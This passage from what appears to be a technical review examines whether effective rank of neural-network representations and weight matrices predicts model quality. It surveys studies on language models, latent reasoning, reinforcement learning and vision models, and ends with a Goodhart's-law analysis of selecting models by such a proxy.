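This experiment varies the length of pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of a rise in rank during fine-tuning. The lower win rate also doesn't show that longer pretraining produced worse assistants. When Li and colleagues compared copies tuned on Anthropic's data with one another, those from late in pretraining won nearly half the time against the copy from the final checkpoint. Later checkpoints seem to have been more sensitive to the choice of tuning data but not worse overall.

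Li and colleagues report that rank increased with longer pretraining in this experiment, but the same model's rank correlated at −0.62 with SciQ accuracy, which generally improves with pretraining. These results seem to conflict, though they might come from different parts of the training run.

For RLVR, they used problems from a 2023 mathematics competition and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. They drew N = 512 answers per problem and, if c of them were correct, estimated

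pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat its starting point at pass@16 but lost to it at pass@256. An intermediate checkpoint also beat it at pass@256.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gets 50 of 512 answers right on the first problem and 2 of 512 on the second before training, then 300 and 0 after training. Average pass@16 rises from 44% to 50% because the model now almost always solves the first problem within 16 attempts. Average pass@256 falls from 88% to 50% because the model no longer solves the second problem, which it would usually have solved within 256 attempts before training.

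Li and colleagues suggest that a higher rank helps a model search for solutions. But they measured the rank on web text, and the variety of solutions on mathematics problems. Because the web text was fixed, the fall in rank can't be explained by the model writing more uniform answers. However, measuring the two on different text leaves little evidence connecting rank with search, except that both changed during the same training run.

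A lower rank also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost information. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) gives language models token sequences from a random process with hidden states. To predict a sequence well, a model needs a belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Post-training lowered the effective rank in the later half of the network by 12% to 19%, but the best probes recovered the belief state almost as accurately as before. Their R², the share of variance explained, changed by at most 0.05. Even for the part of the belief state that doesn't affect the next token, R² changed by at most 0.06, with three exceptions in the smallest model.

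The study also trained two Qwen3 models on this task with reinforcement learning. Effective rank fell in every run, but the share of variance devoted to the part that doesn't affect the next token rose or fell depending on the training objective. The drop in rank therefore didn't show which information had become more prominent.

### Diff-eRank and the case for a lower rank

In *Diff-eRank* (2024), Wei, Tan and colleagues proposed scoring a language model by how much training reduces the effective rank of its representations. They argue that an untrained model represents text chaotically and that training removes redundant information, so a larger reduction should mean a better model.

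To calculate the score, they take the last layer's representation of every token in a text, subtract the average, and scale each result to length 1. They form the covariance matrix of these vectors and compute the entropy H of its eigenvalues. After doing this for every text with both an untrained and a trained copy of the model, they calculate

Diff-eRank = exp(average H, untrained) − exp(average H, trained)

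If training lowers the effective rank from 100 to 40, the Diff-eRank score is 60. Each matrix holds the tokens of a single text, so Diff-eRank measures variation within texts, whereas Li and colleagues measured variation between them.

Wei and colleagues tested five sizes of OPT, a family of language models. They used PIQA, which tests everyday knowledge of the physical world, and the background passages from Dolly, a set of instruction data.

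| OPT parameters | Diff-eRank on Dolly | Loss reduction on Dolly | Diff-eRank on PIQA | PIQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 54.4 | 7.68 | 4.65 | 61.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 76.4 | 8.32 | 6.29 | 71.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 83.0 | 8.45 | 6.77 | 73.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 89.6 | 8.60 | 6.95 | 75.6 |
| 13 billion | 89.8 | 8.65 | 7.27 | 76.7 |

Diff-eRank puts the models in the same order as loss and accuracy. The agreement is looser on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where the largest model has the highest Diff-eRank but is slightly less accurate than the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

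Diff-eRank also rose with model size in two other families, OpenELM and Cerebras-GPT. Wei and colleagues conclude that it could help to evaluate different model families, but their results don't support using it to compare one family with another. The smallest OpenELM model has a higher Diff-eRank than the largest Cerebras-GPT model (114.8 versus 77.8) but a lower average accuracy on two benchmarks (61.8% versus 70.6%).

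Even within a family, Diff-eRank may partly measure width, a problem RankMe also had in the survey of vision models. Suppose an untrained model gave each of a text's 200 tokens an independent random vector. The effective rank, computed from squared singular values, would be about 176 for vectors of length 768, the width of the smallest OPT model, and about 196 for vectors of length 5,120, the width of the largest. If training reduced both ranks to the same value, the wider model's Diff-eRank would be about 20 higher. Real untrained networks aren't this simple, but publishing the untrained and trained ranks separately would show how much each contributes to the trend.

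The choice of layer matters even more. On Dolly, only the last layer's Diff-eRank rose consistently with model size. In the first layer it fell from 73.1 for the smallest model to 41.8 for the largest, and in the middle layer it fell and then rose. Wei and colleagues reasonably argue for using the last layer because it brings together the whole network's processing, but they would have reached the opposite conclusion from the first layer.

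The Diff-eRank paper contains little evidence about changes during training. It reports an experiment that trained OPT-1.3B, an already pretrained model, further on Wikipedia. Diff-eRank rose from 2.140 to 2.161, then fell to 2.156 as the model began to overfit, while accuracy rose from 33.2% to 34.0%, then fell to 33.6%. These changes are in the expected directions but tiny.

Another problem with Diff-eRank is that it is highest when the trained model's rank is as low as possible, so a model whose token representations all lay along one line would get the best possible score. Wei and colleagues exclude such cases by defining the measure only for well-trained models, but anyone using it must then establish by other means that a model is well trained.

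### Reasoning in hidden states

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in words. Latent-reasoning models keep these steps as lists of numbers and put only the answer into words. Researchers have studied rank in correct and incorrect latent reasoning, and before and after reward training.

*Latent Thinking Optimization* examines Huginn-3.5B, which goes through 32 internal steps by default, on arithmetic word problems and Python programming tasks. Each step produces a matrix with one row per token of the answer. In the later steps, reasoning that led to correct answers had a lower effective rank than reasoning that led to wrong ones, which the paper interprets as less noise. The reasoning behind correct answers also had higher entropy, which the paper interprets as richer information.

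These two results can both hold, even though effective rank is the exponential of an entropy, because the paper computes effective rank from the singular values and entropy from their squares. If effective rank were also computed from the squares, it would be higher for the correct reasoning.

Both results can hold for the same data. Take one matrix with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 2, and another with two singular values of 4 and twenty of 0.2:

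| Measure | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4 and twenty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 3.79 | 8.14 |
| Effective rank on squared values | 3.17 | 2.37 |
| Stable rank | 1.75 | 2.05 |

The first matrix resembles the correct reasoning in all three respects, including its lower stable rank, which the paper reports as higher anisotropy. The second has a long tail of weak directions, which together contribute a lot when the singular values are used directly but little once they are squared. If the wrong reasoning has such a tail, it is plausibly noise, but we can't tell from the spectrum whether it is noise or useful detail.

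*Latent Thinking Optimization* cites Wei and colleagues for effective rank, but their measure uses the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, so it is closer to what the paper calls entropy. Correct reasoning had higher entropy, which is the opposite of the pattern in Diff-eRank. The comparison also combines all the problems in each dataset. Easy problems probably supply more of the correct reasoning, so part of the difference could come from the problems themselves.

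In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, You, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to apply reinforcement learning to latent reasoning, which lacks the token probabilities that the usual algorithms need. They used it on two latent-reasoning methods, each with two small language models. Pass@8 and pass@16 improved in all 12 combinations of method, model and benchmark, by up to 12 percentage points, but the rank fell in every combination they measured.

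The paper's "effective rank" uses the formula for stable rank. Each matrix has only six rows, one per reasoning step, so its rank can't exceed 5 after centering. The measurements cover the first 32 problems of each dataset.

For the method You et al. examined this way, the angle between consecutive steps also increased after training. This is compatible with a lower rank, because steps can be far apart and still lie mostly along one line. They conclude that the steps became more distinct while the reasoning concentrated on fewer task-relevant directions. They did not test whether those directions were relevant, for instance by removing the others.

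This does not necessarily conflict with the Tülu results, where a falling rank accompanied less varied answers. Pass@16 improved there too, and the loss appeared only at much larger numbers of attempts, which You and colleagues did not test in these experiments. Their rank is also a poor measure of variety, because they ran each problem 16 times with random variation and averaged the runs at each step before computing it. Averaging removes most of the differences between attempts that pass@k depends on.

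### Differences between layers

Entropy also varies between the layers of a single model. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested layers on 32 tasks that use a model's representations to compare or classify texts, and found that intermediate layers consistently gave better features than the final one. They explain this as a balance between compressing and preserving information, which would mean that neither the highest nor the lowest entropy is always best.

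*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a similar advantage for intermediate layers in three architectures. Using the best intermediate layer instead of the last one raised average accuracy by at least 2%. In Llama3-8B, the entropy of the intermediate layers' representations had a correlation of −0.43 with performance on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

That correlation is moderate, and depth is a likely confounder, as it was in the layer comparison for α-ReQ. Still, the advantage of intermediate layers casts doubt on judging a whole model by the rank of its last layer, especially for someone who plans to use representations from its middle layers.

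### Whether higher or lower is better

Part of the disagreement over the sign comes from papers measuring different things.

| Study | One row of the matrix | Variation measured | Value associated with better results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | last token of a text | between texts | higher, then lower |
| Wei and colleagues | one token | within a text | lower |
| *Latent Thinking Optimization* | one token | within an answer | lower, or higher if squared |
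| You and colleagues | one reasoning step | between steps | lower |

Variation within texts and variation between texts can change independently, so one model could score well both on Diff-eRank, by having low variation within texts, and on a RankMe-style measure, by having high variation between them.

In the SciQ experiment, removing the 50 strongest directions barely changed accuracy, but removing the rest made it collapse. This is direct evidence against treating weak directions in pretrained language models as noise, which papers that favor a lower rank tend to do.

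The relationship between effective rank and model quality changes sign within a single pretraining run, as the model moves from learning short phrases to using longer contexts. Because the model, texts and formula were the same throughout, differences in measurement can't explain the whole disagreement between results. Goodhart's law can't explain it either, since nobody was selecting or training for rank.

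Neither the highest nor the lowest rank would reliably identify the best checkpoint from such a run. The checkpoint with the highest rank would probably come from the end of the entropy-seeking phase, before most of the improvement on TriviaQA. The one with the lowest rank could come from warmup, when the model was still repeating the same word.

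## Experiments that vary the training settings

Researchers cannot separate the effect of rank from the effect of time by following a single training run. If they train their own models, they can keep the data and architecture the same, change one setting, such as the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples in each update), and measure how rank and performance change.

Varying a training setting shows how that setting affects rank and accuracy, but it doesn't by itself show whether rank affects accuracy. A higher learning rate might reduce accuracy by lowering the rank, or it might affect the two separately, for example because large updates wipe out weak directions and also overshoot good solutions.

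Comparing several settings helps to tell these cases apart. If settings affected performance only through rank, a given rise in rank would have the same effect whichever setting produced it. If performance improves in one sweep and worsens in another while rank rises in both, the settings must also act in other ways. Rank could still have a modest benefit that these other effects hide, but one could not tell from rank alone which model is better.

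### Rank collapse in reinforcement learning

Early support for the idea that low rank harms a network came from reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement learning methods train a value network to predict how much reward will follow each available action. The training target is the reward the agent just received plus the network's own, slightly discounted, prediction for the next situation. This is called bootstrapping because the network learns partly from its own output. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed record of earlier play.

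Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the 99% threshold rank of the value network's last hidden layer. After an initial period of learning, the rank fell steeply on Atari video games, simulated robots and small grid worlds. In offline training on Atari, the rank of the 512-unit layer often ended between 20 and 100. The agents' scores generally worsened as the rank fell. When agents played while learning, more updates per step of play led to an earlier collapse in rank and worse scores.

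Kumar and colleagues tested possible causes of the collapse one at a time. Using four times as much data did not prevent it, and neither did restarting the network with fresh weights before each round of training. The collapse disappeared when they trained the network on the observed rewards that followed each action, without bootstrapping. They concluded that bootstrapping was the main cause.

They also proved that bootstrapping lowers rank in simplified models. In one of these, the map from rewards to predicted values after k rounds of training contains the sum

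I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1)

where I is the identity matrix and S is a fixed matrix that combines the discount, the environment and the network's preference for smooth functions. Take two directions in which a symmetric S has singular values of 0.9 and 0.5. They have equal weight in the sum after one round, weights of 1.9 and 1.5 after two, and weights of about 10 and 2 after many. The sum becomes less even with every round, although in this example it levels off at five to one.

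The evidence that the collapse does harm is weaker than the evidence that it happens. The best evidence of harm comes from the grid worlds, where the optimal values can be calculated exactly. When Kumar and colleagues fitted these values with a linear function of the network's features, the error rose as the rank fell, so the features had lost something the agent needed. On Atari, their evidence was mainly that rank and scores fell together, and both depended on the number of updates. They also tried a loss term that keeps the rank up, which a later section covers along with other rank penalties.

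### What a broader sweep did to the correlation

In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) call the causal reading of these results the "rank collapse hypothesis" and note that Kumar and colleagues had not concretely proposed it. They tested the hypothesis with the same threshold rank on bsuite (a collection of small test problems), Atari, and DeepMind Lab (3D tasks that require memory).

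The first Atari experiments covered a narrow sweep, with one algorithm, a batch size of 32 and a few learning rates. In this sweep, agents with a higher rank tended to score higher. Later experiments added other models and a much wider range of settings, and the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed ranks did as well as the best in the narrow sweep, and some with high ranks did badly.

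A low rank can mean different things at different times in training. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in the training of a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard value network. The rank first collapses within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learns simple behaviors. It then rises and levels off as the agent learns complex behaviors that score well. In some runs it later collapses again, often to 1, and the scores often collapse too. Li and colleagues saw phases similar to the first two in language models, but the later fall in rank there accompanied better answers.

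The learning rate determines how far an agent gets through these phases. Across 12 learning rates, the rank was low at both ends of the range. Agents with very low learning rates were still in the first phase, and agents with very high ones had reached the third. A low rank alone would therefore not show whether an agent has barely started learning or can no longer learn.

Several changes raised the rank without improving the agent:

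- Replacing ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, with tanh units, which do not, raised the final rank by about 67 but did not reliably raise scores.
- A contrastive loss called CURL, which works much like SimCLR, prevented the collapse when its weight was close to 1, but scores fell. With moderate weights, neither rank nor scores changed much.
- Networks that simply imitated the recorded player had a much higher rank than the DQN agents but scored lower.

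The comparison with imitation is the weakest of these, because an imitator can hardly do much better than the player it copies. Gulcehre and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, in which they copied an agent partway through training, froze the original's weights, and trained the copy on games the original played. When the copy learned from observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets, its rank rose but its scores still fell.

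Imitation learning, which is ordinary supervised learning with no bootstrapping, also led to rank collapse at high enough learning rates. This further weakens the case that bootstrapping is the cause. The rank of value networks collapsed at lower learning rates, so bootstrapping probably makes the problem worse but is not necessary for it.

### Where the link held, and why it may have

The correlation between rank and score was strong for DQN agents with ReLU units and a fixed architecture, especially after long training. Gulcehre and colleagues trained 256 configurations on two Atari games and compared the quarter with the highest ranks to the rest. Among ReLU networks, the high-rank group's normalized scores were higher by 0.11 on Asterix and 1.1 on Gravitar. Among tanh networks, the differences were −0.005 and 0.24. Gulcehre and colleagues call these figures average treatment effects,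 but they sorted finished runs by rank rather than assigning ranks to networks. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as any other correlation, as they acknowledge.

Dead units probably explain much of the difference between ReLU and tanh. A dead ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, so it contributes a column of zeros to the representation matrix. A layer of 512 units with 450 dead ones therefore has a rank of at most 62. High learning rates and small batches produced more dead units, and the number of dead units correlated strongly with the rank. Networks with tanh units have no dead units of this kind, and their rank did not collapse on DeepMind Lab, but it did when Gulcehre and colleagues used ReLU in the same networks.

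A high learning rate may therefore kill units, which lowers both the rank and the score. Losing units is one way of losing directions, so the dead units are not purely a common cause of the two declines. But the loss of units explains why switching to tanh raised the rank without helping in the same way. The low-rank networks performed poorly only when the rank was severely low, so most of the variation above that level seems to have been harmless.

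Even in this favorable setting, how well rank worked for choosing a learning rate depended on the length of training. Gulcehre and colleagues measured regret, the normalized gap between the chosen agent and the best one. One sentence in the paper reverses the scale, but the paper's conclusions only make sense if lower is better. After 2 million updates, choosing the highest rank gave an average regret of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the fewest dead units. After 20 million updates, the average was 0.40 for rank and 0.25 for dead units. By then, rank had collapsed at most learning rates and no longer distinguished between them.

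### Late-training degradation in small language models

A similar hypothesis arose for language models, but it concerns the unembedding matrix, the weight matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token.

*Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters get worse late in pretraining. The 160-million-parameter model answered 79.6% of SciQ questions correctly at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last. In models below 410 million parameters, the singular values of the unembedding matrix evened out during training until they were nearly equal. Then one suddenly became much larger than the rest, at about the time performance dropped.

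Godey and colleagues blame the narrow hidden states of small models. If hidden states have 512 dimensions, the matrix of next-token scores for all possible contexts has a rank of at most 512, while the true next-token probabilities vary in many more ways. The researchers also froze several larger models and trained new output layers with a cap on their exact rank. Performance fell when the cap was below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

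Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested whether low effective rank causes the late degradation. They trained an OLMo-style model to match the configuration of Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. The only architectural difference was that the new model ran the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer one after the other, instead of side by side as Pythia does.

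| Model | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | drops sharply | gets worse |
| OLMo-14M, matched | does not collapse | does not get worse |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens, batch size 32 | falls gradually to a much lower level | does not get worse |

The matched model is just as narrow as Pythia-14M, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the degradation. The third model shows that a network can have a low-rank unembedding matrix without getting worse, although it trained on far fewer tokens than Pythia's 300 billion and may have stopped before it would have degraded. Kulkarni and colleagues write that low rank is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the degradation. Their runs support only the claim that it isn't sufficient, since no run got worse while its rank stayed high. They suspect that the side-by-side attention contributes,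 and that a sudden drop in rank may matter more than a low rank.

Capping the exact rank of the output layer during training does make models worse. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with identical backbones but different limits on the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. Both the loss and the benchmark scores improved with every increase in the limit. The model with the highest limit needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with the lowest limit had after 11 billion. Godey and Artzi attribute this mainly to learning signals losing most of their strength as they pass back through the narrow layer.

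This is a real intervention, but on exact rank, so it doesn't show whether making the output layer's singular values more even would help.

### 108 models, one setting at a time

Kulkarni and colleagues also trained 108 OLMo-style models of 4 to 75 million parameters on the Pile, a large text dataset. At each of six model sizes, they varied the batch size, the weight decay (which pulls weights toward zero), the learning rate, how far the learning rate falls by the end of training, and the number of training tokens. The same baseline appears in all five sweeps, so the 18 variants of each size contain 14 distinct combinations of settings. They measured the entropy-based effective rank of the unembedding matrix and divided it by the model's width.

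Models with a higher rank generally had a lower loss, but models with similar losses could have very different ranks. Models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5 had ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Among the smallest models, those with a loss around 6.5 had ranks from 10% to 80%.

The table gives the Spearman correlations between rank and loss on five tests. A negative correlation means that higher rank tended to accompany lower loss. The correlations in the second column control for the training settings.

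| Loss measured on | Raw correlation | Controlling for settings |
|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Programming code, as a different kind of text | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Text like the training data, after quantization | −0.69 | −0.21 |
| Mathematical web pages, after fine-tuning on them | −0.64 | −0.18 |
| Text like the training data, after that fine-tuning | −0.63 | −0.18 |

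Only the correlation for quantization remained statistically significant. Another table in the paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the first test, but that is still far below the raw value. Adding the rank to a model that already used size, computation and token count did not improve its predictions of loss on familiar text at all.

A model's ordinary loss is a good guide to how it will do on unfamiliar text, since it had an almost linear relationship with loss on code. Neither rank nor pretraining loss reliably predicted how well fine-tuning would work. Rank also had hardly any relationship with forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. The models with the weakest weight decay had the most collapsed unembedding matrices, yet they tended to do best on the original kind of text after fine-tuning.

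Controlling for the settings has a pitfall of its own. If larger batches improved the loss by raising the rank, holding the batch size fixed would remove that genuine effect along with the spurious ones. A small correlation after such a correction therefore can't show that rank is irrelevant. The individual sweeps are more informative:

| Change in settings | Effective rank | Loss on text like the training data |
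|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | changes little | changes a lot, in a direction that depends on size |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of near zero | rises | rises |
| More tokens | rises | falls |

If higher rank were the main cause of better performance, the last two columns would move in opposite directions throughout. They clearly do so only in the sweep over the number of tokens. Even that sweep is ambiguous, because Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of updates the same by raising the batch size from 32 to 512 as they went from 8 to 128 billion tokens. The larger batches could have raised the rank while the additional text lowered the loss.

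The high-rank models that performed badly had mostly trained on few tokens with large batches. With 8 billion tokens and sequences of 2,048 tokens, a batch size of 32 gives about 122,000 updates, while a batch size of 512 gives about 7,600. A randomly initialized matrix has a nearly maximal effective rank, so some of these models may have had a high rank because they had learned little. Kulkarni and colleagues make a related point when they compare high-rank matrices to those of randomly initialized models. The worst models had high learning rates that stayed relatively high until the end of training, and they were not the most collapsed.

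Changing the architecture gave similarly mixed results. Some models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which is called tying. In the 4-million-parameter model, tying raised the rank from 49% to 56% of the maximum but worsened the loss from 6.68 to 6.78. In the 75-million-parameter model, it raised the rank from 85% to 88% and improved the loss from 4.62 to 4.59.

Rank may become more informative in larger models. After controlling for the training settings, the correlation between rank and loss was 0.02 for the smallest models and −0.48 for the largest, and only the latter was significant. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that their small models were more often trained with batches too large for them, which raises both rank and loss. With 18 runs per size, the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that the result for tiny models holds for the models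 people use.

### The representations barely moved

Kulkarni and colleagues mainly study a weight matrix, so their work does not directly test RankMe or the other measures of activations. They also computed the effective rank of last-layer representations, using the last token of each text. It barely changed with most settings, including batch size, which had a large effect on the unembedding matrix, but stronger weight decay raised it somewhat.

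Across all 108 models, a higher representation rank accompanied a *higher* loss, with a correlation of 0.77. This fell to −0.01 once Kulkarni and colleagues accounted for model size and the number of tokens. The two matrices therefore gave raw correlations of opposite sign in the same models, and neither was robust. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the two ranks interchangeably.

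The choice of matrix matters in robotics too. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) compared two network designs for controlling walking robots. They measured the effective rank of the matrix that describes how small changes in the robot's observations alter its actions. Averaged over all states, it was 9.77 for one design and 9.85 for the other, although one design made the joints jitter about half as much. The rank of the hidden features was about 20 dimensions higher for the smoother design.

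### Matched runs and useful warnings

Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing ranks only between models trained under matched settings, and only alongside tests of what the models can do. They also advise against stopping a run just because its rank is falling, since some of their best models had a fairly low rank. Their matched-settings rule is stricter than RankMe's, which allows comparisons between runs of the same method with different weight decays. Taken literally, the stricter rule would rule out using rank to choose settings, which is what RankMe is for. That may be too cautious for self-supervised image models, where choosing settings by rank often worked, but there is no comparable success for the unembedding matrices of language models.

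Runs that differ only in their random seed meet the stricter rule, and among them a falling rank can be a good warning. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 612 reinforcement learning runs on simulated robots, using very wide value networks and many updates per step of play. In some runs, the predicted values kept growing until a safeguard stopped the training. With identical settings, this happened within 80,000 steps in 31 of 64 runs on a two-legged walker and 11 of 32 on Ant, a four-legged robot.

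Bu and colleagues asked whether measurements from the first 15,000 steps could identify these runs. They report the AUC, which is roughly the chance that a run that will fail ranks as riskier on a given measurement than one that won't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Early signal | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in effective rank after learning starts | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Growth of the predicted values | 0.78 | 0.98 |
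| Share of nearly inactive units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The fall in rank predicted failure about as well as the growth of the values, but it is less convenient to track because it needs an extra measurement, while the training program computes the values anyway. The fall in rank also doesn't seem to come first. In 24 failing runs that Bu and colleagues logged more closely, the rank departed from its baseline in only 14, typically 500 steps after the values did. This is consistent with the rank being a proxy that predicts failure without causing it.

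On another task, in which a robot called HalfCheetah learns to run, the rank collapsed and more than three quarters of the units became nearly inactive, but no run failed and the scores kept rising. Bu and colleagues call this collapse survivable. It may still have slowed learning, because periodically resetting the value network led to higher scores with all six seeds they compared. Rank collapse therefore accompanied failure on some tasks but, at most, slower learning on HalfCheetah.

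Low rank was also informative about quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Among the smallest models in the 108-model study, those trained with weak weight decay did well at full precision despite an extremely low rank, but got much worse after quantization. Their ordinary loss would not have revealed this problem. The pattern was less consistent in the largest models.

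Rank collapse can also be a sign of severe damage. *Force without transmission* (2026) studies language models in which the stable rank of the last block collapsed. Their loss was 1.73 to 1.94 nats higher than that of healthy networks trained on the same data, and barely better than that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Another 4,000 training steps did not restore the rank in any of the eight collapsed networks in the main experiments or the ten in a replication. The high loss alone would have revealed a problem, but the rank also showed where in the network to look.

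## What happens to a correlated measure under selection and optimization

Most of the experiments so far changed rank only as a side effect of some other setting. Their correlations describe networks that nobody had chosen or trained for a high rank, and may not hold for networks that somebody had. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy and a goal can come apart under this kind of pressure:

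| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example with effective rank | Needs an agent that games the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for whatever else raises it | The run with the highest rank partly owes it to a lucky random seed | No |
| Extremal | Extreme values of the proxy arise under unusual conditions, where the old relationship fails | A network gets close to the maximum rank only by filling directions with noise | No |
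| Causal | Somebody changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal | A loss term evens out the spectrum without adding information | No |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the measure | A developer rescales a model's outputs to climb a leaderboard sorted by rank | Yes |

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures, but causal failure requires an intervention. Regressional failure is the main problem for a proxy that predicts quality poorly, while causal failure occurs when a proxy predicts quality without influencing it. When a proxy decouples from quality, the failure is usually extremal.

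### Picking the best of 20

Suppose someone picks the model with the highest RankMe score out of 20, hoping for high accuracy. In the survey of 260 vision models, the correlation between RankMe score and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.24. We assume that the two are jointly normal with this correlation, and measure both in standard deviations from the average model.

The highest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen model's rank is therefore about 1.87 above average, but its expected accuracy is only 0.24 × 1.87 ≈ 0.45 above average. Choosing by accuracy itself would gain the full 1.87. About one time in three, the model with the highest rank would be less accurate than the average candidate. (The survey used Spearman's correlation. The equivalent ordinary correlation for normal data is 0.25, which barely changes the result.)

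The expected gain grows slowly with the number of candidates, because the highest of n normal draws grows roughly as the square root of log n. With 1,000 models to choose from, the expected gain would be 0.78.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional mechanism as probably the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right correction. Someone who knows the correlation can expect a gain of 0.45 instead of 1.87. This corrects the forecast but doesn't change which model has the highest rank.

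Random seeds can contribute much of the noise. In *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026), a study of reasoning in small GPT-2 language models, three runs with identical settings but different seeds ended with effective ranks of 4, 12 and 13. Their accuracies were 81.25%, 82.81% and 78.91%, so choosing the highest rank would have picked the least accurate model. These percentages match 104, 106 and 101 correct answers out of 128, so the differences in accuracy may also be due to chance.

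### Why the tail of the discrepancy matters

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a proxy M as the sum of the goal G and a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

Here G would be accuracy, M would be rank on a suitable scale, and ξ would be everything else that raises or lowers the rank. If G and ξ are independent, the correlation between M and G is 1/√(1 + v), where v is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G. A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a v of about 16.

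When both parts are normal, the expected goal follows a simple rule, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also uses:

expected gain in G = gain in M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

In the best-of-20 example, the winner's M is about 7.8 units above average. Only 0.45 of that comes from the goal and the rest comes from the discrepancy, but the expected goal keeps rising as long as M does.

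Other distributions of the discrepancy give different results. Suppose half the candidates are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0), and someone keeps only those whose M exceeds a threshold. To be kept, a bad candidate needs a discrepancy larger by 1 than a good candidate does. The table shows the share of good candidates among those kept, for a normal discrepancy with standard deviation 1, an exponential one with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1.

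| Threshold | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With the normal distribution, a discrepancy above 10 is thousands of times rarer than one above 9, so nearly everything that passes a threshold of 10 is good. With the power law, it is only about 27% rarer, so passing the threshold is weak evidence of quality. The power law also does best at the lowest threshold, so results under mild selection would not help predict what happens at higher thresholds.

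El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for goals that vary continuously. If the goal is bounded and the discrepancy between measure and goal is exponentially distributed, the expected goal levels off, so further optimization is useless. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law, the expected goal rises and then falls back to the average of unselected candidates, so further optimization is harmful. They call this the strong form. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

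Selecting on a measure can fail even when the measure correlates strongly with the goal. When the discrepancy between the two is heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest never selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. By this rule, keeping the top 5% would require a correlation of about 0.999. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored best on the measure achieved less than 2% of the best available value of the goal.

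The outcome can be worse when the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which bad candidates tend to have the largest discrepancies, so optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. This is a plausible worry for rank, because a network full of noise has low accuracy and a rank far above what its accuracy would suggest.

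Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a "benign" case, in which the proxy becomes uninformative among the top candidates while the goal keeps improving. In the jointly normal example, the correlation drops from 0.24 to about 0.09 among the 5% of models with the highest rank, but their mean accuracy is half a standard deviation above the overall average. A vanishing correlation among the top candidates therefore doesn't show that selection has done harm.

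It is unclear which of these cases applies to effective rank. The correlation studies don't show the shape of the tail, and the top 5% of a survey of 260 models is only 13 models. Effective rank cannot exceed the width of the layer, so theorems about thresholds that rise without limit don't apply directly. The practical question is what fraction of networks near the top of the range are poor, and training for high rank could increase that fraction.

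*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimization breaks a proxy's correlation with the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, because that goal has no mathematical description. This is less of an obstacle for effective rank, because researchers can measure held-out accuracy, though only after training the network.

### Ninety directions of noise

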